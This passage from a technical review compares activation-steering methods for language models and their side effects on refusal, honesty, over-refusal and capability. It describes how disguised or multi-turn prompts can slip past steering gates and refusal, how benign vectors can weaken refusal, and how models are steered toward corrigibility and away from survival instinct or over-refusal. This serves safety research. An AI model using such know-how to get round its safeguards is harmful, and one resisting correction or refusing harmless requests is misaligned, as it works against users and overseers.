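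The target method moves every such token to the same position, s, which lies a chosen number of standard deviations beyond the average for good replies. The best settings for Llama used 36 standard deviations for honesty and 24 for compassion. The mirror method moves a token further the more misaligned it is, and at α = 1 it reflects the token across the boundary. Suppose the boundary is 2 and the target is 6. The target method moves tokens at −1 and 1.9 to 6, while the mirror method at α = 1 moves them to 5 and 2.1. Neither method changes a token at 2.5.

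A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the desired trait and, separately, for coherence (fluency, structure and grammar). The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B at the best settings that kept at least 90% of an aligned model's coherence.

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence (honesty test) | Compassion | Coherence (compassion test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
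| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Malicious prompt, fixed steering | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Malicious prompt, target method | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Malicious prompt, mirror method | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

Selective steering restored alignment no better than fixed steering in these single replies. The target method was about as good, and the mirror method was 13 points worse on honesty and 7 points worse on compassion. Coherence improved only in the compassion test.

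Selective steering showed advantages on other measures. Fixed steering lowered scores on AlpacaEval, MMLU and MT-Bench (a test of multi-turn conversation), while the mirror method preserved them best. In conversations of 5 or 10 turns, all three methods kept the models honest or compassionate, but fixed steering caused the most repetition. Responses under fixed steering also became less coherent over the 10-turn compassion conversations, while those under the selective methods stayed coherent.

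The target method did reduce Llama's capability when steering it towards honesty. Herbster and colleagues found that many tokens in neutral text, such as MMLU questions, fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the gate fired on them. The mirror method uses the same boundary and must have fired on the same tokens. It probably did less harm because it hardly moves tokens just below the boundary, while the target method pushes them all the way to s. A correction that shrinks near the boundary reduces the harm from a gate's mistakes, which may matter as much as making fewer of them.

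Steering only the generated tokens, not the prompt, was a cruder form of selection. It kept replies slightly more coherent, but honesty reached only 38 to 42 instead of 62 to 77. Much of the correction evidently has to happen while the model processes the malicious instructions.

None of these tests shows whether honesty steering weakens refusal, the side effect that Mahmoud and colleagues found with truth vectors. Herbster and colleagues list refusal among the behaviours they have not yet studied.

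### Disguised and unfamiliar prompts

A gate detects inputs that resemble the examples used to build it, so someone who wants harmful help has a reason to write prompts that look different. Disguised prompts may get past both the gate and the model's own refusal, because both can depend on the same internal signs of harmfulness. If disguised requests lie close to harmless ones in activation space, as Goyal and Daumé's plot suggests, a condition vector built from undisguised requests would give them a low score, and the gate would leave steering off where it is most needed.

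The evidence for this failure is mostly indirect. WildGuard's unsafe prompts include disguised ones, and the gate in the Phi-3 Mini experiment missed some unsafe prompts, but O'Brien and colleagues do not report how many of the missed prompts were disguised. They argue that conditional steering is probably vulnerable to attacks, as prompt classifiers are known to be. The developers of the test prompts had also trained the gate, which gave it an advantage.

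A gate that checks one prompt at a time may not detect a multi-turn attack until late in the conversation, because such attacks begin with innocent questions and approach the harmful request gradually. Constant steering reduced the average success rate of these attacks on Phi-3 Mini from 55.9% to 32.6%. O'Brien and colleagues tested conditional steering only on single prompts, so their results don't show how much of that protection a gate would preserve.

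Unfamiliar harmless prompts cause the opposite error. The bias gates in *SteeringSafety* and the honesty boundary in Llama 3.3 70B both triggered steering on text that didn't need it. In *PatchBench*, where the harmless prompts closely resemble harmful ones, even methods designed to steer selectively could cause severe over-refusal.

Token-by-token steering has done well in some unfamiliar settings. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs, Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method and 75.5% with the mirror method. Steering the impostors in Among Us, a game in which some players must deceive the rest, raised the honest side's win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and 80% with the mirror method. These results show that the honesty direction carries over to new situations, but they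 are weaker evidence about the gate, because a gate that fired on nearly every token would also do well on a test that measures only honesty.

The effect of a gate error depends on whether the vector strengthens or weakens refusal. If it strengthens refusal, a harmful request that the gate misses goes to the unsteered model, which may still refuse. But steering a harmful request by mistake makes the model less safe than it was originally if the vector weakens refusal, whether intentionally or as a side effect. The truth vector that Mahmoud and colleagues built for Llama 3 8B raised attack success on AdvBench from 0.8% to 74.8% at full strength. Suppose a gate applied this vector only to factual questions but mistook 5% of harmful requests for factual questions. If these errors were independent of the effect of steering, attack success would be about 4.5%. If attackers learned to phrase harmful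 requests so that the gate mistook half of them for factual questions, attack success would be about 38%.

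## Can side effects be limited when the intervention is designed?

A gate protects only the inputs it leaves unsteered. Researchers can also limit side effects while computing the intervention, by restricting what it may change. They might limit how much it affects ordinary text, require activations on harmless inputs to stay the same, or require the steered model to match a safer model on chosen prompts. Each restriction applies directly only to the examples used to compute the intervention, so its value depends on how well those examples represent other inputs.

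### A budget shared across neurons

In the H-Neurons experiments, Gao and colleagues used a classifier to pick a small set of neurons and scaled them all by the same factor. This ignores how much each neuron contributes to the behaviour and how much the model relies on it for ordinary text. *CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces capability-preserving neuron steering, which accounts for both by giving every feed-forward neuron its own scaling factor.

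Let Δ_j be the change in neuron j's scaling factor. At Δ_j = 0 the neuron is unchanged, and at Δ_j = 0.5 its activation is 1.5 times as large. The method needs two numbers for each neuron:

- g_j is the rate at which the log-probability of certain target words rises as Δ_j increases.
- F_j is the sensitivity of the model's output on ordinary text to a change in the neuron.

To find the target words, the researchers sample responses from the unmodified model, keep those that show the behaviour, and mark the words that express it, such as "not ethical" in a refusal. They then try to make refusals and correct answers more likely, and toxic words less likely. They compute g_j by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of the target words' log-probability and summing over all token positions. One backward pass gives g_j for every neuron.

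The researchers estimate F_j from continuations that the model writes for Wikipedia passages. They measure how much the log-probability of each continuation changes per unit of Δ_j, square the result and average over continuations. Half of F_j × Δ_j² then approximates the KL divergence that the change causes. The approximation has no linear term because KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing changes, so its slope there is zero.

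The method chooses the changes that give the largest estimated gain within a budget ε:

Maximise g·Δ, subject to ½ΔᵀFΔ ≤ ε

At the best solution, moving a little of the budget from one neuron to another can't increase the gain. The gain per unit of extra cost, g_j / (F_jΔ_j), must therefore be the same for every neuron, which makes each Δ_j proportional to g_j / F_j. Spending the whole budget fixes the multiplier:

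Δ_j = c × g_j / F_j, where c = √(2ε / (sum of g_k² / F_k over all neurons))

Suppose there are only two neurons, with g = (2, 2), F = (1, 4) and ε = 0.5. Changing either one helps the target behaviour equally, but changing the second disturbs ordinary text four times as much. The sum is 4/1 + 4/4 = 5, so c is √(1/5), or 0.447.

| Method | Change to neuron 1 | Change to neuron 2 | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
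| Best solution | 0.894 | 0.224 | 2.24 | 0.50 |
| Equal scaling | 0.447 | 0.447 | 1.79 | 0.50 |
| Best solution, clipped at 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.224 | 1.95 | 0.38 |

The best solution gains 25% more than equal scaling with the same level of side effects, because it makes most of the change where the side effects are smallest.

The full F is a matrix with an entry for every pair of neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, so F would have over 200 billion entries. Wu and colleagues keep only the diagonal, one entry per neuron, which ignores how changes to two neurons can reinforce or cancel each other. If the two neurons in the example had an off-diagonal entry of 1, the true penalty for the best solution would be 0.7 instead of 0.5.

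To prevent extreme changes, the researchers add the median of all the F values to every F_j, since a neuron with an F near zero would otherwise receive a huge change. They also clip the scaling factors to between 0.25 and 1.75 in the safety and toxicity experiments, but not in the hallucination experiments. Without clipping, one factor in Qwen3 4B would have differed from 1 by more than 42, far outside the range where the approximations hold. At most 0.35% of neurons reached the limit at any setting.

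The approximations are good within a moderate range. When the researchers halved the activations of 8,000 neurons at a time, nearly all the predicted changes in target words and in KL divergence were within 20% of the measured changes.

The scaling factors can be built into the model's weights, because multiplying a neuron's activation by 1.5 has the same effect as multiplying its output vector by 1.5. CANS therefore adds no computation when the model runs. It is a form of fixed steering, since the factors are the same for every input.

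### What CANS gained and what it cost

Wu and colleagues tested safety on the 400 requests in HarmBench, toxicity on 600 prompts that tend to provoke it, and hallucination on 400 TruthfulQA questions not used to compute the scaling factors. Capability is the average score on MMLU, IFEval and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of reasoning tasks. For toxicity, the unwanted rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations is toxic.

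| Target | Model | Unwanted behaviour | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Llama 3 8B | 14.00% → 1.00% | 68.87% → 65.31% |
| Safety | Qwen3 4B | 15.50% → 1.75% | 74.48% → 73.37% |
| Toxicity | Llama 2 7B | 37.33% → 16.50% | 36.48% → 37.89% |
| Toxicity | Qwen3 4B | 19.17% → 1.00% | 74.48% → 74.96% |
| Hallucination | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.75% → 0.75% | 73.07% → 73.01% |
| Hallucination | Qwen3 4B | 32.50% → 29.75% | 74.79% → 74.90% |

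CANS worked well in five of the six cases. In Qwen3 4B it barely reduced hallucination, and no other method did much better. The best result, 28.50%, came from silencing H-Neurons and was only five questions better than the result for CANS. The researchers suggest that a few marked words may be poor guidance for hallucination, which depends on what the model knows.

The table shows the budget that gave the lowest rate of unwanted behaviour on the test prompts themselves, so results on new prompts may be slightly worse. Each capability test has about 550 questions, so a difference of about a point in the average could be due to chance.

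The comparison with H-Neurons tests usefulness, which the original study did not. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers used a classifier to select 68 neurons and scaled them down by different amounts.

| Method | Hallucination | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 17.75% | 73.07% |
| H-Neurons × 0.75 | 12.00% | 71.46% |
| H-Neurons × 0.5 | 6.75% | 68.35% |
| H-Neurons × 0.25 | 3.25% | 64.69% |
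| H-Neurons silenced | 0.25% | 55.65% |
| CANS | 0.75% | 73.01% |

Silencing the H-Neurons nearly eliminated false answers but lowered capability by 17.42 points. CANS reduced false answers almost as much and lowered capability by only 0.06 points. None of the three weaker H-Neuron settings did better than CANS on either measure.

Another baseline ranked neurons by g alone, without F, and scaled the top ones equally. In Llama 3 8B, it cut attack success to 1.25%, about as low as CANS did, but capability fell by 8.56 points, compared with 3.56 for CANS. This suggests that including F helps preserve capability, although the baseline also differs from CANS in scaling only a limited set of neurons, all by the same factor.

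The comparison with fine-tuning is less fair. In Qwen3 4B, for example, fine-tuning left a toxicity rate of 4.50%, compared with 1.00% for CANS. But training stopped early if the fine-tuned model's capability or rate of unwanted behaviour fell below that of CANS, so the comparison doesn't show how much fine-tuning could have reduced unwanted behaviour.

### Fewer false answers, or fewer answers?

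The 0.75% hallucination rate for Llama 3.1 8B is suspiciously low. It means that a judge model accepted 397 of the 400 answers as true, whereas the human participant in the original TruthfulQA study was truthful on only 94% of the questions. Scaling neurons also can't teach a model new facts.

Abstention is a likely explanation. The hallucination rate is the share of answers not judged truthful, so replacing a false answer with an abstention lowers it. The training examples also include abstentions. For example, CANS makes the target answer "I don't know" more likely when the question is what you can say to open any door. The near-zero hallucination rate after silencing H-Neurons could have the same cause.

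Wu and colleagues did not measure informativeness, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from abstaining. They did not measure over-refusal either, and CANS may have increased it by making refusal phrases more likely. A model that also refused harmless requests would not score worse on HarmBench. Stable scores on MMLU, BBH and IFEval don't rule out over-refusal, because these tests contain few requests that sound dangerous.

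### Leaving harmless activations where they are

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, address over-refusal more directly. Instead of adding the same refusal vector to every activation, they compute a steering vector from the activation itself:

h' = h + αMh

Here M is a matrix that the researchers fit for each steered layer. It should satisfy two conditions, where r is the refusal vector:

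Mh ≈ 0 for harmless prompts

Mh ≈ r for harmful prompts

The first condition, the null-space constraint, makes M map every direction present in harmless activations to zero, so M can act only on the remaining directions.

Take a model with two coordinates, and suppose that every known harmless prompt has an activation on the horizontal axis, such as (2, 0) or (5, 0). A harmful prompt has the activation (3, 4), and r is (−2, 4). To leave the harmless prompts alone, M must ignore the first coordinate. The solution is:

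M(x, y) = y × (−0.5, 1)

The harmful prompt receives 4 × (−0.5, 1), which is exactly the refusal vector r, and the harmless ones receive nothing. A new harmless prompt at (4, 1), slightly off the axis, receives (−0.5, 1), a quarter of r. A disguised harmful prompt at (6, 1) receives the same addition, which may be too small to make the model refuse.

In practice, harmless activations have at least a small component along nearly every direction. Sheng and colleagues therefore recorded activations for about 14,000 harmless prompts, ranked the directions by how large the activations' components along them were, and treated the lowest 60% as if those components were zero. They then fitted M on 2,000 harmful prompts, with a penalty on large entries.

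The safety test applied seven kinds of attack, all absent from the training data, to 100 AdvBench requests. The utility score averages the share of safe XSTest prompts answered, the quality of responses to AlpacaEval instructions, and accuracy on two sets of maths problems.

| Model | Steering | Attacks refused | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 48.0% | 92.4% | 67.1% |
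| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed refusal vector | 100.0% | 4.0% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 20.6% | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed refusal vector | 100.0% | 71.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 75.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 24.7% | 82.0% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fixed refusal vector | 99.4% | 6.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% | 62.4% |

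AlphaSteer kept most of the added safety and lowered the score on safe XSTest prompts by at most 2.8 points. In the same experiments, all three models scored zero on both sets of maths problems with CAST's on-off gate. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the maths problems fell on the refusal side of the gate's threshold.

The share of directions treated as empty controls the trade-off. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

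| Directions treated as empty | Attacks refused | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.8% | 92.8% | 67.4% |
| 30% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 60% | 91.9% | 91.2% | 67.3% |
| 90% | 97.9% | 88.4% | 63.4% |
| 99% | 98.8% | 78.0% | 42.1% |

With more directions available, M can respond to more of the harmful prompts, but it also responds to more of the harmless ones. The 30% setting matches or beats the researchers' choice of 60% on both safety and usefulness, although the differences are small enough to be noise. Beyond 60%, safety increases further but usefulness falls.

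The steered Llama model still refused 95.5% of the requests under an automated attack designed with full access to it, compared with 79.5% under a fixed refusal vector and 57.5% without steering. The largest model in any of these tests had 9 billion parameters, and Sheng and colleagues did not test models that reason before answering.

### Searching for a replacement vector

*Steering Externalities* showed that benign vectors for compliance and output format can weaken refusal. Li and colleagues found that deleting a vector's component along the refusal direction left most of this side effect in place. Aravindan and colleagues tried the same repair on their own vectors, but it didn't fully restore safety in Qwen2.5 7B, and it weakened the intended effect in Llama 3.1 8B.

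Their method, OPIUM, searches for a different vector that has the wanted effect without the side effect. To repair a vector that weakens refusal, it minimises the sum of two distances:

Loss = |z_new(x) − z_steered(x)|² + w × |z_new(y) − z_unsteered(y)|²

Here x is a harmless prompt, y is a harmful one, and z is the activation of the last token at a later layer. The new vector should make the model resemble the steered model on harmless prompts and the unsteered model on harmful ones. The weight w sets how much the second aim matters. OPIUM also gives the new vector the same length as the original, since a shorter vector would reduce the side effect just by steering less. For a refusal vector that causes over-refusal, the model should instead resemble the unsteered model on harmless prompts and the steered model on harmful ones.

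OPIUM repaired vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown) and survival instinct using only 32 harmless and 32 harmful prompts. In Qwen2.5 7B, the original corrigibility vector raised attack success on HarmBench from 28.7% to 45.0%. With the repaired vector, attack success depended on which later layer OPIUM compared.

| Layer compared (Qwen2.5 7B, steered at layer 18) | Attack success | Preference for corrigible answers |
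|---|---|---|
| 22 | 28.4% | 68.7% |
| 24 | 26.6% | 68.7% |
| 26 | 32.2% | 69.0% |
| Final layer | 34.1% | 70.7% |

Every setting improved on the original vector, but two left the model less safe than without steering. Giving the safety term more weight did not help. When OPIUM compared final-layer activations, increasing this weight (w) from 10 to 25 raised attack success from 33.1% to 34.7%. The researchers have no principled way to choose which layer to compare.

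In Llama 3.1 8B, steering reduced attack success from 25.6% to between 15.9% and 23.7% across all settings tested. A replacement that perfectly matched the unsteered model on harmful prompts would have left the rate at 25.6%, so matching one activation evidently doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. The additional refusals seem beneficial, but they could extend to harmless requests, and Aravindan and colleagues tested over-refusal only for refusal vectors.

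OPIUM has less freedom than AlphaSteer because its output is a single vector. This vector moves harmful and harmless activations by the same amount at the steered layer, so any difference in effect must come from how later layers respond. This may be why OPIUM lost most of the added safety when it repaired the refusal vector in Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers also expect OPIUM to fail where the wanted and unwanted effects are closely linked. For example, a vector that makes a model answer in another language should also make it refuse in that language, but OPIUM would pull the refusals back towards English by matching the unsteered model on harmful prompts.

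### Steering several behaviours at once

A developer may want a model to be more truthful, less toxic and less biased at the same time. The simplest approach is to add the steering vectors for these behaviours together, but they can interfere with each other. For example, if two vectors of length one have a cosine of −0.3 and each is added with a strength of 5, the activation moves only 3.5 units along the first vector, because the second pushes it back by 1.5. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 warning from van der Weij and colleagues that conflicting vectors can weaken both behaviours.

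Their own method, MAT-Steer, combines a separate vector v_t for each behaviour with a gate G_t that sets its strength on each token:

h' = h + G_1(h)v_1 + G_2(h)v_2 + …

G_t(h) = sigmoid(w_t·h + b_t)

It trains the vectors and gates together, with four aims:

- Activations from bad responses should resemble those from good responses after steering. The method compares whole distributions, which captures differences in spread that an average would miss.
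- Gates should stay near zero on activations from good responses.
- Few gates should open on any one token, even in bad responses.
- The vectors should be at right angles to each other.

MAT-Steer then rescales each steered activation to its original length. In the example above, if the two vectors were at right angles, the activation would move the full 5 units along each.

Nguyen and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards truthfulness and away from toxicity and bias at the same time. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy on a benchmark for each behaviour. LITO is a later variant of ITI.

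| Method | TruthfulQA | Toxigen (toxicity) | BBQ (bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| ITI | 52.7% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| LITO | 58.6% | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9% | 57.6% | 60.3% |

All three scores improved by 8.5 to 12 points, so the vectors did not cancel each other out. The gates seem to matter more than the right angles. On TruthfulQA, training with only the first aim gave 53.8%. Adding the penalty for opening several gates raised this to 56.7%, while the right-angle penalty instead raised it only to 54.4%. The full method without rescaling reached 59.9%.

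A separate comparison of ways to select tokens is hard to interpret because it is labelled as a test of Llama 3.1 8B, but its baseline scores match those listed for Qwen2.5 7B in another table.

On open-ended text, the researchers steered for up to five qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and coherence. With GPT-4 as the judge, MAT-Steer beat ITI in 71.6% of cases, and its advantage grew by 9 points as the number of qualities rose from one to four. These scores only compare the two methods, so they don't show whether the text got worse as more vectors were added.

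CANS instead combines interventions by applying them in turn. Wu and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B against hallucination, then toxicity, then harmful compliance, computing each new set of scaling factors on the model from the previous stage. The model lost less capability than one fine-tuned on the same three targets in the same order. However, they estimated F only once, on the original model, so the budget becomes less accurate as the model changes.

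### How far the constraints hold on new inputs

The CANS budget limits the average change over a set of Wikipedia passages, which still permits large changes on rare inputs. Over 1,000 passages, an average KL divergence of 0.01 could come from 0.01 on every passage, or from 10 on one passage and zero on the rest. Wikipedia passages also contain no requests, so the budget does not penalize refusing harmless ones. The researchers found a similar trade-off with capability when they used ordinary instructions instead. Adding harmless requests that sound dangerous would penalize over-refusal, but they did not test this.

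AlphaSteer comes closest to a guarantee. M produces no steering from the directions counted as occupied, so any steering on a new harmless prompt comes only from the part of its activation outside them. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sheng and colleagues found that the occupied directions held between 95.9% and 99.3% of the squared length of harmless test activations, averaged for each layer. Taking the square root of the remainder, the part outside had roughly 8% to 20% of the activation's length. If M responds strongly to that part, the steering can still be noticeable.

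Coverage depends on the training prompts. Removing all the maths problems lowered the share inside for maths prompts from 97% to 92%, which increased the part outside from about 17% to 28% of the length. Llama's maths scores did not drop, but Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95% to 91%. Using 3,000 harmless prompts instead of about 14,000 caused a larger loss, lowering Llama's utility from 67.3% to 52.9%. XSTest may also be easier than the harmless neighbours in *PatchBench*.

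The null-space constraint gives no guarantee about harmful prompts. For those, M relies on a pattern learned from 2,000 examples, and new attacks may not fit it. When an unfamiliar attack scrambled the text of requests, Llama refused none of them at a strength of 0.4 and 84% at the default strength of 0.5. A small error in the chosen strength could therefore remove most of the protection.

OPIUM has no comparable rule for new inputs. It fits one vector to 64 prompts, or 160 for the over-refusal experiments, and only testing can show whether the match holds for other prompts. The HarmBench results in Llama 3.1 8B are encouraging because the search did not use those prompts, but the same test in Qwen2.5 7B shows that a poor choice of layer can undo the benefit.

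The angles between MAT-Steer's vectors don't depend on the input, but training encourages right angles without guaranteeing them. Even if the vectors were at exact right angles at the steered layer, later layers may not preserve those angles. The gates, like any classifier, can also misclassify unfamiliar text.

Making the steering vectors perpendicular to one another also does not ensure that they leave other behaviours unchanged. Vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and bias could be mutually perpendicular while each had a cosine of −0.3 with the refusal direction. Adding all three, each at a strength of 2, would then move activations 1.8 units away from refusal. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the steered models still refused harmful requests.

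## How does steering compare with prompting and fine-tuning?

Prompting or training a model may produce the same behaviour as even a carefully designed steering vector. In the broadest comparison so far, no steering method clearly beat a well-written prompt. Steering does better in some narrower tests and when a prompt can't be relied on.

### What each option changes

A prompt changes only the model's input text, while an activation edit changes what the model computes from that text. Fine-tuning changes the weights, either through a small LoRA add-on or by training all the weights to reproduce example responses, as in full supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

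| Option | What it requires | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A written instruction, which the model must process with every request | Delete the instruction |
| Activation edit | Access to the model's internals and usually some example texts | Set the strength to zero |
| LoRA | Examples and a training run | Remove the add-on |
| Full SFT | Examples and enough memory to train the whole model | Return to a saved copy of the original |

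The methods also differ greatly in how many numbers they add or change. In Llama 3.1 8B, a steering vector for one layer has 4,096 numbers. A rank-one LoRA adapter for a square weight matrix of the same width has two vectors of that length, or 8,192 numbers. Full SFT can change all 8 billion weights.

Steering overlaps with changing a model's weights. A fixed vector αv has the same effect as a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output, so developers can store it with the weights, as they can with the scaling factors in CANS. A rank-one LoRA adapter amounts to a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. In *Representation Tuning*, Ackerman (2024) found honesty vectors in Llama 2 13B and fine-tuned them into the model, which had a similar effect to adding them while the model ran.

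Storing a fixed steering vector in the weights makes it easier to deploy but no safer. The model computes exactly the same outputs either way, so the side effects are the same.

### The broadest comparison

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on 500 target concepts, but it measured only two side effects, loss of fluency and of relevance to the user's instruction. Newer steering methods have beaten prompting on AxBench. Yang and colleagues used SteerScope to test whether steering keeps that advantage when more side effects are counted.

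One study compared 19 steering methods with four baselines on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The main baseline, Prompt Steering, uses an instruction that another language model writes for each concept. The others are a fixed one-sentence prompt, LoRA and full SFT. The study tested steering methods with adjustable strength at 5 to 14 strengths.

SteerScope has 15 metrics. One is efficacy, which GPT-4o-mini scores from 0 to 2 based on how clearly a response expresses the target concept. Another 11 measure side effects: relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, maths, exact instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, harmful compliance and over-refusal. The last three measure how well steering carries over to other languages, how much training data it needs and how much the choice of examples matters.

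The researchers combine the side effects into one number:

Composite side effect = average over the 11 measures of (worsening ÷ range of the measure)

Any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than Prompt Steering also had a larger composite side effect. The strongest competitor was A-PSR, which learns to imitate the effect of a prompt. It steers every layer and uses the model's activations to set the steering strength for each token. At the steering strength that worked best overall, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

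A composite of 0.12 means the measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range. Every measure might have worsened by 12 points out of 100, or one by 60 points and the other ten by about 7. The composite is the same in both cases, although the second could be a serious safety problem.

A-PSR expresses concepts more strongly than Prompt Steering, so both methods can lie on the Pareto frontier. The table shows this for the 9B model on SteerScope's language tests. Figures are changes from the unsteered model on a two-point scale, and "other languages" is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

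| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 1.46 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 1.42 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
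| Full SFT | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The two prompts differ from each other as much as many of the methods do. The one-sentence prompt told the model to mention the concept even if doing so made no sense, and the model's answers became much less relevant.

With most methods, the model expressed the concept about as strongly in other languages as in English, but the side effects were larger. In the 2B model, 11 of the 13 methods with a substantial effect reduced relevance more in other languages than in English, and 9 reduced fluency more. A developer who chooses the steering strength using only English prompts could therefore underestimate the damage in other languages.

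### Why trained steering methods did better

Methods that train the intervention generally had better trade-offs than methods that compute it directly from activations. A difference-in-means vector is the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of examples, and it is calculated without testing how it affects the model's output. Training adjusts the intervention based on that effect.

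Training alone isn't enough, however. SSV, a trained vector added at one layer, raised concept expression in the 9B model by only 0.19 points and lowered relevance by 0.70 points. Part of A-PSR's advantage may come from its gate or from acting on every layer. The single-layer methods all steered layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model but only 48% through the 9B model. Some of them might have done better at another layer.

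### How far the SteerScope ranking holds

The composite weights the 11 side effects equally, which is an arbitrary choice. To test whether this choice mattered, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method or strength expressed concepts more strongly than Prompt Steering with a smaller composite side effect. When all sets of weights were equally likely, Prompt Steering was unbeaten in more than 99.8% of draws for both models. When most of the weight fell on a few side effects, this dropped to 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects therefore has a small chance of finding a better method or strength.

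This test covers only Prompt Steering's rank. The other methods ranked differently depending on the side effect, especially for over-refusal. The methods that did best on over-refusal were often not the best on the other measures, so a good composite score is a poor indicator of whether a steered model refuses harmless requests.

The choice of targets limits the conclusions more than the weights do. SteerScope mostly tests whether a model can work a given concept into its response, which is a natural task for a prompt. It covers truthfulness and refusal only as side effects of steering. The comparison with training is also limited. SteerScope tested full SFT on only 20 of the 500 concepts because of its cost, and it ran LoRA and SFT at a single setting, so neither has a curve to compare with those of the steering methods.

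### Turning a steering vector into weight edits

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, did target refusal and truthfulness. They use steering vectors to decide which attention heads and neurons to edit permanently. For each one, they measure how closely its average output lines up with the steering vector v for that layer:

g = cos(v, average output)

They then set the size of the edit, λ:

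λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

Here ρ limits the total amount of editing, and α controls how many components stay unchanged. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.8, a component needs a score above 0.4 or below −0.4 to be edited. A score of 0.45 gives a λ of 0.5, a score of −0.5 gives −1, and a score of 0.3 gives zero.

For an input x, the edited component adds this to its usual output:

Extra output = λ(k·x)v

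Both k and v have length one, and k is the input direction that most affects the component's output along v. The edit therefore has a large effect when the component's output along v was already strong and a small one otherwise, so the amount of steering varies with the input even though the weights are fixed.

The table shows results for Llama 2 7B when the aim was to make it refuse harmful requests more often. Refusal is the average under two automated attacks, and utility is average accuracy on maths, programming and commonsense questions. AUSteer steers the model by scaling selected activations.

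| Method | Harmful requests refused | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| ITI, safest setting | 81.8% | 9.0% |
| ITI, balanced setting | 70.5% | 27.2% |
| AUSteer, safest setting | 87.5% | 16.0% |
| AUSteer, balanced setting | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |

Steer2Edit dominates both ITI settings and the safest AUSteer setting. The balanced AUSteer setting remains on the Pareto frontier because its utility is about two points higher than Steer2Edit's.

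Sun and colleagues also measured over-refusal on the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. The original Llama 2 7B refused 60.1% of them. Steer2Edit raised this to 66.4%, and fixed steering raised it to 65.8% at a strength where the model refused only 60.5% of the harmful requests. Steer2Edit therefore improved safety far more for about the same increase in over-refusal.

The loss of utility was greater in a larger model. In Llama 2 70B, Steer2Edit raised refusal of harmful requests from 66.6% to 97.0% but lowered utility from 51.8% to 35.7%. Fixed steering at strength 1 reached only 78.9% refusal but kept utility at 48.1%. A developer who needs the model to do maths might well choose fixed steering.

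When used to increase truthfulness, Steer2Edit raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 40.3% to 53.1% and lowered its utility from 65.8% to 62.7%. Across the two models in this test, it was on average 9.8% more truthful than the best steering baseline at the same utility. But each question offers only one true and one false answer, so the test can't measure abstention. Sun and colleagues did not report whether the more truthful models still refused harmful requests. This omission matters because the edits for truthfulness and for safety both fell mainly on a small number of attention heads, and Mahmoud and colleagues found heads that affect both hallucination and refusal.

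Steer2Edit also did better than fine-tuning, but the comparison favours Steer2Edit. Full fine-tuning increased refusal but caused over-refusal and large losses of utility, while rank-one LoRA changed almost nothing. For the safety test, the fine-tuned models were trained only on refusals of harmful requests, whereas the steering vectors also drew on helpful answers to harmless questions. Training only on refusals is likely to make a model refuse too much, so including the helpful answers would have made the test fairer. The refusal-protecting fine-tuning of Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, lost much less utility. CANS also beat fine-tuning, though the researchers stopped that training early.

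The search effort was also unequal. For Llama 2 7B, the search for Steer2Edit settings covered a coarse grid of 125 combinations and a finer grid of another 125, while the search for the main steering baseline varied only its strength. The credit-risk example from Feurer and colleagues showed that such a difference can decide which method wins.

### Combining a prompt with steering

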